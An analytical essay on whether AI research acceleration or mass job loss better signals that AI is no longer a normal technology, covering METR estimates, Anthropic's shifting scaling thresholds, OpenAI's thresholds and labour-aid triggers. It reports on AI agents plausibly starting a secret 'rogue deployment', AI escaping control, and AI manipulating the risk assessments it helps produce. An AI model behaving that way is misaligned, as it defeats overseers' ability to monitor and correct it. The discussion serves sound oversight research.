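It is harder to say how creative the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs within a day, but understanding it will take much longer. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge also contributed to the proof, though he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

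Narayanan's distinction between tasks that can and can't be checked is more convincing than his remark about creativity. Mathematics is among the easiest intellectual work to check. A computer can easily reject a million bad proofs and recognise the one that works, so an AI can learn from its attempts without a human judge. The proofs are evidence against Narayanan's inference that AI will lack creativity because nobody can test for it. Nobody needs such a test if creative ideas help an AI find proofs that a computer can check.

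The proofs are therefore fairly strong evidence that AI can become better than people at the parts of AI research with a clear score, such as making training code faster. Even in those parts, though, testing an idea may take a week on expensive chips, whereas checking a step in a proof takes little computing. The proofs are much weaker evidence that AI could go on to learn nursing or management, and they provide almost no evidence about how fast society would change. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

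Eliezer Yudkowsky took the result more seriously, calling the Riemann hypothesis the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" that people had named in advance. That people named it in advance gives it some weight, but the proof is a useful warning only if the skill behind it is also the skill that would make AI dangerous, which is disputed.

The proofs clearly show that people had predicted the pace badly. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize, by the end of 2026. Both camps made a similar mistake in November 2025, when six of their members wrote in Asterisk that they expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science,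 that prediction failed more than two years before that date.

Some people have responded by choosing a harder test. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a researcher who argued, less than a week after the announcement, that AI cannot be creative because no AI has posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed to panic once AI solved Millennium problems and AI agents broke out of containment. Someone who names a new test each time AI passes the old one has no criterion, though it is reasonable to ask whether AI can pose good questions, since choosing questions is a large part of research.

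In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight, which the AI proofs have not done. Even if they are right about what mathematics is for, this does not make AI less capable, because an engineer can rely on a theorem that nobody understands.

Their complaint does point to a bottleneck of the kind Narayanan describes. Tao warns in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that results could arrive faster than people can review and absorb them. Mathematicians would still decide which results matter and what to work towards. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges them to treat their field's future as a choice rather than wait to see what happens. So in mathematics, AI's abilities may already have broken with the past while human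 institutions still determine how fast people use the results.

### Whether discovery has sped up elsewhere

If AI had become a generally better researcher, discoveries should be coming faster in many fields. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records of discoveries and checked whether the rate had changed from about January 2026.

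The clearest change was in computer security. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, at least 18 of which AI had found. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, but Cunningham and Rush considered the evidence weak. They wrote before the Navier-Stokes, Unique Games and Riemann proofs, so their caution about mathematics is out of date.

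None of seven measures of better algorithms showed a clear acceleration. These included the strength of a chess program, the speed of a commercial optimisation tool, and the time needed to train a small language model in a public contest. The contest result counts against the claim that AI is accelerating AI research, because the contest resembles that research more closely than number theory does. AI had contributed five improvements to the contest, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

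METR's later finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace makes the contrast more puzzling. Cunningham and Rush offer several possible explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to look for security flaws, or AI may be better suited to some fields than to others. The fields that seem to have accelerated may also have better records. Finally, AI companies may be finding better algorithms and keeping them secret. Anthropic has limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building advanced language models, at first without telling users. Contestants who use public models may therefore get worse research help from AI than the company's own staff do.

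In security, as in software, the increase is smaller when measured by practical effects. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% over the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so this gap may still close.

### The case for watching jobs

Mass displacement has the advantage of measuring something people care about for its own sake. Most people care more about whether they can earn a living than about how quickly a capability index rises. The criterion also requires no theory about how research affects society. If a large share of workers cannot find comparable work because machines do it, firms must already have overcome the problems of reliability, tacit knowledge and regulation.

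Evidence of job loss is also public. Governments survey households and employers every month, and an AI company cannot redact the results. But to know how fast research is moving at Anthropic, outsiders have to rely on what the company lets METR see.

But this evidence comes late, because wages could rise steeply before they collapse, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model. 80,000 Hours expects a similar rise early in automation, because tasks AI cannot yet do, including many manual jobs, would become bottlenecks and pay more.

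Job losses also have many causes, and employers have reasons to misreport the causes. Narayanan says he and his colleagues examined cases where companies attributed layoffs of software engineers to AI, and each company was under financial pressure. Investors would probably rather hear that a company is modernising than that it is short of money.

A more basic objection to the mass displacement criterion is that people can lose control of AI without mass job loss, in which case labour statistics would not show it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assesses the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone knowing.

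*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, rejects the labour market as a test. It accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but argues that slow adoption reflects institutions rather than AI. This is fair if the question is what kind of thing AI is, but Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is about how AI affects society. Institutions are part of society, so slow adoption is evidence in their favour.

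### Four combinations

Either a research speed-up or mass displacement could happen without the other. In late 2026, research has sped up without mass job loss, which both camps would expect at this stage. The best evidence to decide between them would come from outside the laboratories. If each new model became much more reliable in ordinary workplaces, the obstacles Narayanan describes would be weakening.

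A secret intelligence explosion would be the extreme case of a research speed-up without mass displacement. Suppose that a company automates its research in January and stops releasing its best models because they are more valuable as researchers than as products. By December it has AI far beyond anything on the market. Nobody has lost a job to these systems, since no other employer can use them, so the unemployment rate doesn't reflect the advance. Public benchmarks don't either, because they include only the models that the company chose to release. Outsiders might notice unusual purchases of chips and electricity, but these could be hard to spot because AI companies already buy a great deal of both.

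Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such an explosion would happen, but they agree with AI 2027 that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. In the Asterisk essay, both sides call for quick public disclosure of the latest capabilities and safety incidents, regular independent audits, including during training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. A secret explosion is a serious problem for both criteria because it would not show up in job figures at all, and only someone with access to the company could see that research had accelerated.

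Mass job loss could also come without a research speed-up. If AI stopped improving in 2028 and firms spent the next fifteen years installing it in every office, many people could lose their livelihoods unless new kinds of work appeared fast enough. People who expect a slow takeoff describe a more dramatic version. According to 80,000 Hours, they think AI cannot speed up its own algorithms much, but its revenue pays for more chips and later for robots, which earn more revenue. In GATE, an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, this process starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. Output doubles within five years, and its growth rate reaches 20% a year. A government that watched only the efficiency of AI research could miss both scenarios.

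If both happened, research would probably speed up first, since AI companies can use a new model the day they finish it and other employers take longer. Mass job losses would confirm that AI was no longer a normal technology, but by the time they were obvious, most people would already be convinced. The research speed-up could give a year or two of warning before the job losses in a fast takeoff, and much more in a slow one.

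AI would probably be a normal technology if it caused neither a research speed-up nor mass job loss. It might not be, though, because people could still hand over control to it one decision at a time while everyone kept their jobs. Narayanan argues that a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, even if the AI had the right goals.

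### How the two compare

The table sets out the main differences between the two as signs that AI has stopped being a normal technology.

| | Research speed-up | Mass displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Early, possibly years before any wider effect | Late, after employers have adopted AI |
| Visibility | Mostly inside a few companies | Public, in monthly statistics |
| False alarms | New methods, extra chips, flawed benchmarks | Recessions, ageing, layoffs wrongly blamed on AI |
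| Misses | Slow loss of control, job losses from existing models | Secret explosion, loss of control with full employment |
| Reversibility | A company can slow its research, but may be unable to recall an AI that has escaped control | Governments can replace lost income, but less easily lost careers |

The research criterion can produce false alarms. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An observer who treated every acceleration as recursive self-improvement would have raised the alarm too early. Checking what caused a speed-up requires the kind of internal evidence that companies are least willing to publish.

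Research acceleration is a better criterion than mass displacement for judging the risk of losing control of AI. It is only an indirect sign, since research can move quickly under firm human control, but it can give warning while people are still able to act. Missing the change could cause irreversible harm, while the first response to a false alarm can be limited. A government could inspect a laboratory or require it to report how much of its research AI does, then end these measures if the speed-up turned out to have a harmless cause.

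Mass displacement is the better criterion for deciding when to protect livelihoods, because it is the harm itself. A research speed-up may never lead to job losses, which may also happen without one. Acting late is also less dangerous with income support than with oversight of AI companies, because a government can still pay people after they lose their jobs, though it should prepare the scheme in advance. If the United States had used the doubling at Anthropic to trigger mass income support in November 2026, when unemployment was 4.0%, it would have been responding to mass job losses that had not happened. But if it waited for unemployment to rise before inspecting AI companies, an intelligence explosion might be over before the inspections began.

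## Why a threshold is hard to fix in advance

A government that wanted to inspect AI companies once research sped up, or to pay displaced workers once enough jobs were lost, would first have to choose a number as the threshold. Anthropic has had a threshold for the pace of AI research since October 2024, but it has changed the definition several times, and by November 2026 well-informed people disagreed about whether the company had already crossed it.

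### From a thousandfold scale-up to "double the rate of progress"

The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. A model would cross it by causing "dramatic acceleration" in effective training compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better methods. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after the main training run added a factor of 3, for a combined gain of about 35-fold a year. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, which squares the yearly gain to 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

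In February 2026, Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept 2018 to 2024 as the baseline but left out the thousandfold figure. A model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of that period's progress into one.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the historical average with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Progress now had to reach twice that rate to cross the threshold. The company also added that the threshold would be crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

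Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, has stricter wording. For the threshold to be met, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. It must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the April wording required only that it could.

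A made-up example shows how much these changes matter. Suppose capabilities rose by an average of 7 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and the fastest sustained rate before AI helped was 10 points a year. Suppose they now rise by 15 points a year, but would rise by only 6 without AI because ideas have become harder to find.

| Version | Baseline | Rate needed | Crossed at 15 points a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
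| 3.0 (February 2026) | Average for 2018 to 2024 | 14 | Yes |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Expected rate without AI | 12 | Yes |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Expected rate without AI and fastest earlier rate | 20 | No |

Anthropic explained the July change with a similar case. The company would not count the threshold as crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI, because whatever was holding progress back might keep offsetting AI's contribution. This is a good reason if the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but a weaker one if the concern is control, because a company in that position would already depend on AI for much of its research. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

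### What crossing it requires

The consequences of crossing the threshold have changed as much as its definition. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic needed security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model, and it expected that it would also need to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned AI to acceptable levels. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this binary trigger with more flexible responses. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

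Under Version 3.4, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically, and become better than the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its own safeguards, all by the time a model reaches the threshold. It also plans to report publicly on this work, subject to outside review. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models will not cause or enable a catastrophe, but it does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

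Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. The company would delay development, if necessary, where it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, or where every competitor that would soon have one had strong safety measures and its own were weaker. Neither condition is easy to meet while several companies have similarly capable models. The dispute about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is therefore mostly about disclosure, review and preparation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought in August that the company was not close to completing the work it had planned.

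### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

In its public risk report that month, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public version could not have known the decision was so close.

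METR accepted that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled, which led Cotra to conclude that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

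Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it is right. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not be the fastest sustained period before AI helped. Brinsa notes that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for part of that period, which would exaggerate the acceleration. But programmers already had Claude Code for the last eight months of it. If Claude Code helped them much, progress without AI would have been slower than METR's baseline, and the acceleration larger than METR measured.

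The condition about AI's role is easier to meet because it requires only that a substantial contribution be plausible. METR's guess of 80% clearly meets it, and Tadepalli's alternative figure of 44% arguably does too. The dispute over attribution therefore matters less for this threshold than for predicting what happens next.

Anthropic also regards a doubling in the pace of progress as only a "potential early warning" of danger. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company describes the most serious case as growth in effective compute of between 10³ and 10¹⁰ within a year. In version 3.4's example, doubling the pace turns 9-fold annual growth into 81-fold. Progress would have to be about three times as fast as that 9-fold baseline to reach the dangerous range. But with the 35-fold baseline of the 2025 policy, doubling the pace gives about 1,200-fold growth, which is within the range.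 How early the warning comes therefore depends on a baseline that Anthropic has estimated only roughly.

### What an estimate of 1.9 implies about a threshold of 2

METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose we treat this interval as a probability distribution, with no other evidence. It extends further above the estimate than below, so an ordinary bell curve fits badly. A better assumption is that the logarithm of the true acceleration follows a bell curve with its middle at 1.9 and a wider upper half than lower half. The standard deviation of the upper half is then (ln 2.8 − ln 1.9) / 1.96, or about 0.20, and

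probability of exceeding 2 = 1 − Φ((ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.20) ≈ 40%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

A single lognormal curve fitted only to the ends of the interval has a median of 2.05 and gives a 56% probability of exceeding 2. Both curves are defensible, but only this one puts the probability above 50%. The choice of data matters more than the choice of curve. METR's estimate was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. If the uncertainty around that figure were proportionally the same, the probability of exceeding 2 would be below 4%.

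More precise measurement would help, but it might not come soon enough. With an interval of this relative width, Anthropic would need an estimate of at least about 2.6 to be 95% confident that it had crossed the threshold, and one below about 1.5 to be 95% confident that it hadn't. A company's estimate could stay between those figures for a long time.

Someone therefore has to decide what happens when the answer is unclear. Under Version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Under Version 3.4, a threshold counts as crossed only once Anthropic determines that it has been. An estimate of 1.9 would require action under the older rule but not under the newer one. This change in the burden of proof may well matter more than any change in the threshold's wording.

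### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produces generational improvements in models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of such an improvement, which would take about four weeks at that pace.

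OpenAI requires stronger security at its High threshold, and at Critical it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Critical requires a much greater acceleration than Anthropic's threshold and carries a much stricter consequence. A laboratory moving at two or even three times its earlier pace would still be far from Critical, so small measurement errors would matter less. But before reaching Critical, a company could pass several points at which people might have wanted to intervene.

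The High threshold doesn't require measuring the pace of progress, but it does require comparing an AI with an engineer, and the two may have very different strengths. OpenAI's agents are good at monitoring training runs and bad at writing inference code, a combination that would be very unusual in an engineer. Whether the agents are as useful as a mid-career assistant depends on how much of each kind of work there is, and researchers will change the mix as they learn what to delegate.

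A "generation" also has no fixed size. If a company released smaller improvements more often and called each one a generation, its generations would get shorter even if capabilities improved no faster.

### Saturated tests and interested judges

An evaluator needs tests that the best models can still fail. In 2025, Anthropic planned to conclude that a model was below both of its research thresholds if it could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This was a sensible early check, but it became useless once models could do those tasks. By August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated, and it rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before.

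CoBench, a newer test, uses problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved and checks whether a model can find the root cause. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which keeps the test hard but makes scores difficult to compare with those on a fixed test. An unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%. But diagnosing a known problem is only part of research, and it isn't obvious that a score of 85% would separate models that could do the rest from models that couldn't.

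Model 2 also shows how much the choice of test matters. Despite its large jump on CoBench, it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capabilities index, which Mowshowitz reckons is about a month's progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic had not trained it much in general skills because it was meant for internal work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not intend to release it. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could build a model that excelled at AI research while neglecting everything else that the index measures, though there is no sign that Anthropic was trying to keep Model 2's score down. A company that wanted to appear to be making fast progress could train on material resembling the tests.

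AI might also distort the evidence without anyone at the company intending it. Anthropic warns that AI may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessments near the threshold, and may be able to manipulate the results.

Another difficulty is that the people who decide have a large stake in the result. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's securities filing as saying that its business plan depends on "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. The filing also warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. These incentives conflict, since investors may welcome faster research while regulators may restrict it, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks it would otherwise play down.

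METR, an outside reviewer, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, and it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could request an outside review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so.

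The July revision made the threshold harder to cross. It took effect on 8 July, one week before the date on which the August report assessed Anthropic's models. Anthropic had a substantive reason for the change, and Mowshowitz considered the new wording harder to parse but fine. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is fixing a flawed definition or raising a threshold it is about to cross.

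Mowshowitz expects AI companies to alter a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous without crossing it. Both responses rely on the companies' judgement, which won't always be good, whereas a threshold set in advance is meant to bind them when they have strong reasons to change their minds. Companies could correct mistakes and still be bound if they applied each new definition only from the following report and published the result under the old definition alongside it.

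### No sharp boundary

In the paradox of the heap, removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Setting a threshold for the acceleration of AI research raises the same problem. If speeding up research by a factor of 1.99 is not dramatic, it is hard to believe that a factor of 2 would be.

Thresholds can still be useful. A driver at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 50, but a speed limit works because everyone knows where it is. It is also reasonable to choose an arbitrary number for deciding when to inspect a laboratory, even though nothing in the world changes at that number.

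In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of capability will produce sudden effects across society, because diffusion takes time. So if a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would not know from this what to do next. They contrast this with the first nuclear explosion, which plainly showed that the bomb worked. Their argument is strong for the effects of AI on hospitals or schools, but weaker for the risk of losing control of AI systems inside the company that builds them, where they can matter before anyone adopts them elsewhere.

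Self-improvement may also have a real boundary, the point at which it starts to sustain itself. Reaching that point depends on the strength of the feedback, not on the current speed of research. Research could be going twice as fast on weak feedback that will soon fade, or only 1.3 times as fast on feedback strong enough to sustain itself. A doubling of research speed is easier to measure than the point at which self-improvement sustains itself, but there is no reason to expect the two to coincide.

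### Narayanan's personal assistant

In a 2025 conversation with Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This was a fair test of his theory, which predicts that developers must make AI reliable in one area at a time, through long experience with real users. An assistant that handled travel, shopping and paperwork without that effort would have contradicted the prediction.

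With less than a month of 2026 left, the test has no clear result. Programmers can already give an agent a long software task with little preparation, so the assistant more or less exists for software. But Narayanan's theory also predicts this, because developers have concentrated their efforts on software and tests are easiest to write there. He still defended the theory in July, and his own team had found that agents' reliability improved much less than their accuracy.

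One difficulty is that Narayanan never defined "worked". Someone who delegates 20 errands a month to an assistant that succeeds 95% of the time will see about one failure a month. That is acceptable if the failure is a badly chosen restaurant but not if it is a flight to the wrong city. A usable version of the test would have specified the errands, the success rate, how serious the mistakes could be, and who would judge. Without those details, Narayanan can reasonably say the test has not been met even if a critic reasonably thinks it nearly has.

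### Triggers for economic aid

Economists have more experience with thresholds because recessions recur and governments publish the data. The best-known example is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It works as follows:

1. Take the average unemployment rate over the latest three months.
2. Find the lowest such three-month average in the previous twelve months.
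3. Subtract the lowest average from the latest one.
4. If the difference is at least 0.5 percentage points, the economy is probably in the early months of a recession.

The Sahm rule would have identified every American recession since 1970 soon after it began. In July 2024, unemployment reached 4.3%, after 4.1% in June and 4.0% in May. The three-month average of 4.13% was 0.53 points above the previous year's lowest average of 3.6%, which triggered the rule, but no recession followed. Sahm had warned that immigration was adding people to the labour force faster than employers could hire them, which raised unemployment without the usual fall in demand for workers. In 2026 low immigration has the opposite effect, so the rule might now miss a real decline.

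Another weakness of the rule for displacement by AI is that it detects only fast changes. The American labour force is about 171 million people. If AI made 50,000 more people unemployed each month and nothing else changed, unemployment would rise by about 0.03 points a month, or 0.35 points a year. The difference would never reach 0.5 points, so the rule would never trigger payments, even though 3 million more people would be unemployed after five years. The rule would miss any steady rise slower than about 71,000 people a month, as well as everyone who stopped looking for work.

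Comparing unemployment with a fixed level would solve this, but the right level changes as the population ages. American law combines the two approaches. Under one optional trigger, a state pays extra weeks of unemployment benefits if its unemployment rate averages at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that states risked failing the comparison with earlier years. In December 2010, Congress let them look back three years instead. Lasting job loss from AI would create the same problem.

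Aid can also depend on the cause of a job loss. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, American workers could get retraining and income support if the Labor Department found that imports had contributed importantly to their dismissal. *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, a list of policy ideas Anthropic published in October 2025, includes a similar scheme for AI. Officials would have to judge, one employer at a time, whether AI had contributed to the job losses. Imports are recorded at customs, but a firm that uses AI to avoid hiring may leave no record of the jobs it would have created. Employers would also have reason to blame AI if that gave their former workers more generous benefits.

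Wage insurance avoids much of the difficulty of fixing a threshold. A worker who loses a job and takes a worse-paid one receives part of the difference in pay for a limited time, whatever caused the loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance paid some workers aged 50 and older half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. A scheme open to everyone would need no national threshold, and its cost would rise automatically if displacement spread. Unlike a trigger based on unemployment, it would respond to falling wages as well as job losses. But it would not help graduates who never got a first job, the group in which AI's effects seem most likely so far.

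### Several markers together

Using more than one marker would make a false alarm less likely. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests for whether AI has left the pattern of earlier technologies:

- whether simple trends still predict how well models perform
- whether AI materially improves its own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight
- whether audits and similar measures still reduce harm
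- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress
- whether labour markets, schools and law can adapt within years, or whether change overwhelms them within months

Makrehchi's tests cover both research and society, which a single figure can't do. Like Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity, they could give a negative result. But Makrehchi sets no numerical thresholds and no rule for combining the answers, so two people could apply the tests to the same facts and disagree about the overall result. In late 2026, for example, chips and energy are still scarce and the labour market is absorbing AI, while forecasts of AI's progress have failed repeatedly.

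A simple rule would be to act when at least two of three markers indicate a change. Suppose each marker gives a false alarm 10% of the time and detects a real change 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, requiring two reduces false alarms to about 3% and raises detection to about 90%. The improvement depends heavily on that independence, because two indices built from the same benchmark scores would tend to be wrong together and the second would add little. A better set of markers would combine an index of capabilities, the measured effect of each new model on researchers' output, and an audit of how much research happens without people.

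Another option Anthropic mentions is adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger weaker versions of the same precautions. A regulator could require more data at a 20% probability that progress had doubled, place inspectors in the company at 40%, and consider limits at 80%. Less would then depend on whether the true multiple was 1.9 or 2.1, though companies would still argue about the probability.

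### Regulating a closed research loop

Narayanan suggests that regulators focus on a closed research loop, which they could identify without a baseline for the speed of research. An inspector would check whether an AI can choose a research direction, run the experiments, judge the results and train its successor without a person approving any of these steps. Regulators could require human approval at specific points, such as before a company trains a new model or gives it access to the company's own systems.

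A rule against fully closed loops, in which AI research runs without human involvement, would address control directly, which is what worries most people about self-improving AI. It would also apply to a company that had never published a benchmark score. But a loop can be very fast while humans are still involved. In August, Anthropic's research was already accelerating, but none of its sampled work ran entirely without human involvement, so the rule would have had no effect.

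Human approval can also become a formality. If agents propose 1,000 changes a day and one person spends eight hours reviewing them, each change gets less than 30 seconds. The rule would need to specify what a reviewer has to understand and how often they can realistically reject a change, and inspectors would have to check both. This is still more practical than measuring what progress would have been without AI, but it requires just as much access to the company.

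### Limits on capability or pace

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Competitors would share these limits, unlike the thresholds a company sets for itself, so no company would fall behind by stopping.

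OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p* to each word that actually comes next, its perplexity is

exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and one that gives it 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure takes longer than an exam to become too easy for models, and an evaluator can calculate it on new text without human grading.

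Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had learned to carry out a week-long research project. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its agents through reinforcement learning with little change in the official measure.

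Kaplan's objections seem decisive against using perplexity as the only measure, but they are weaker against using it as one of several, or against shared limits in general. Defining a limit relative to human performance would raise another problem. Language models were already better than people at predicting the next word in 2022, so human performance on that task is little help in judging where a dangerous level of capability begins.

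Anthropic is not prepared to slow down alone either. Mowshowitz reads its securities filing to mean that the company accepts evaluators inside it but considers any deliberate pacing of progress a matter for the whole industry. Only a government can impose such pacing on companies that refuse to agree to it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for harm from their models' unintended actions. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) notes that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If progress stayed at twice its earlier pace, companies would by then have made as much progress as they used to make in three years.

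To limit pace, a regulator would have to measure it, and would face the same disputes over baselines and benchmarks as Anthropic and METR. It would not have to work out how much of the acceleration was due to AI, though, because the limit would apply whatever the cause. Evaluators inside the companies could see the internal models and the evidence that Anthropic redacted. They could start collecting comparable data well before anyone had to set a limit, and without such data the government would have little basis for choosing one.
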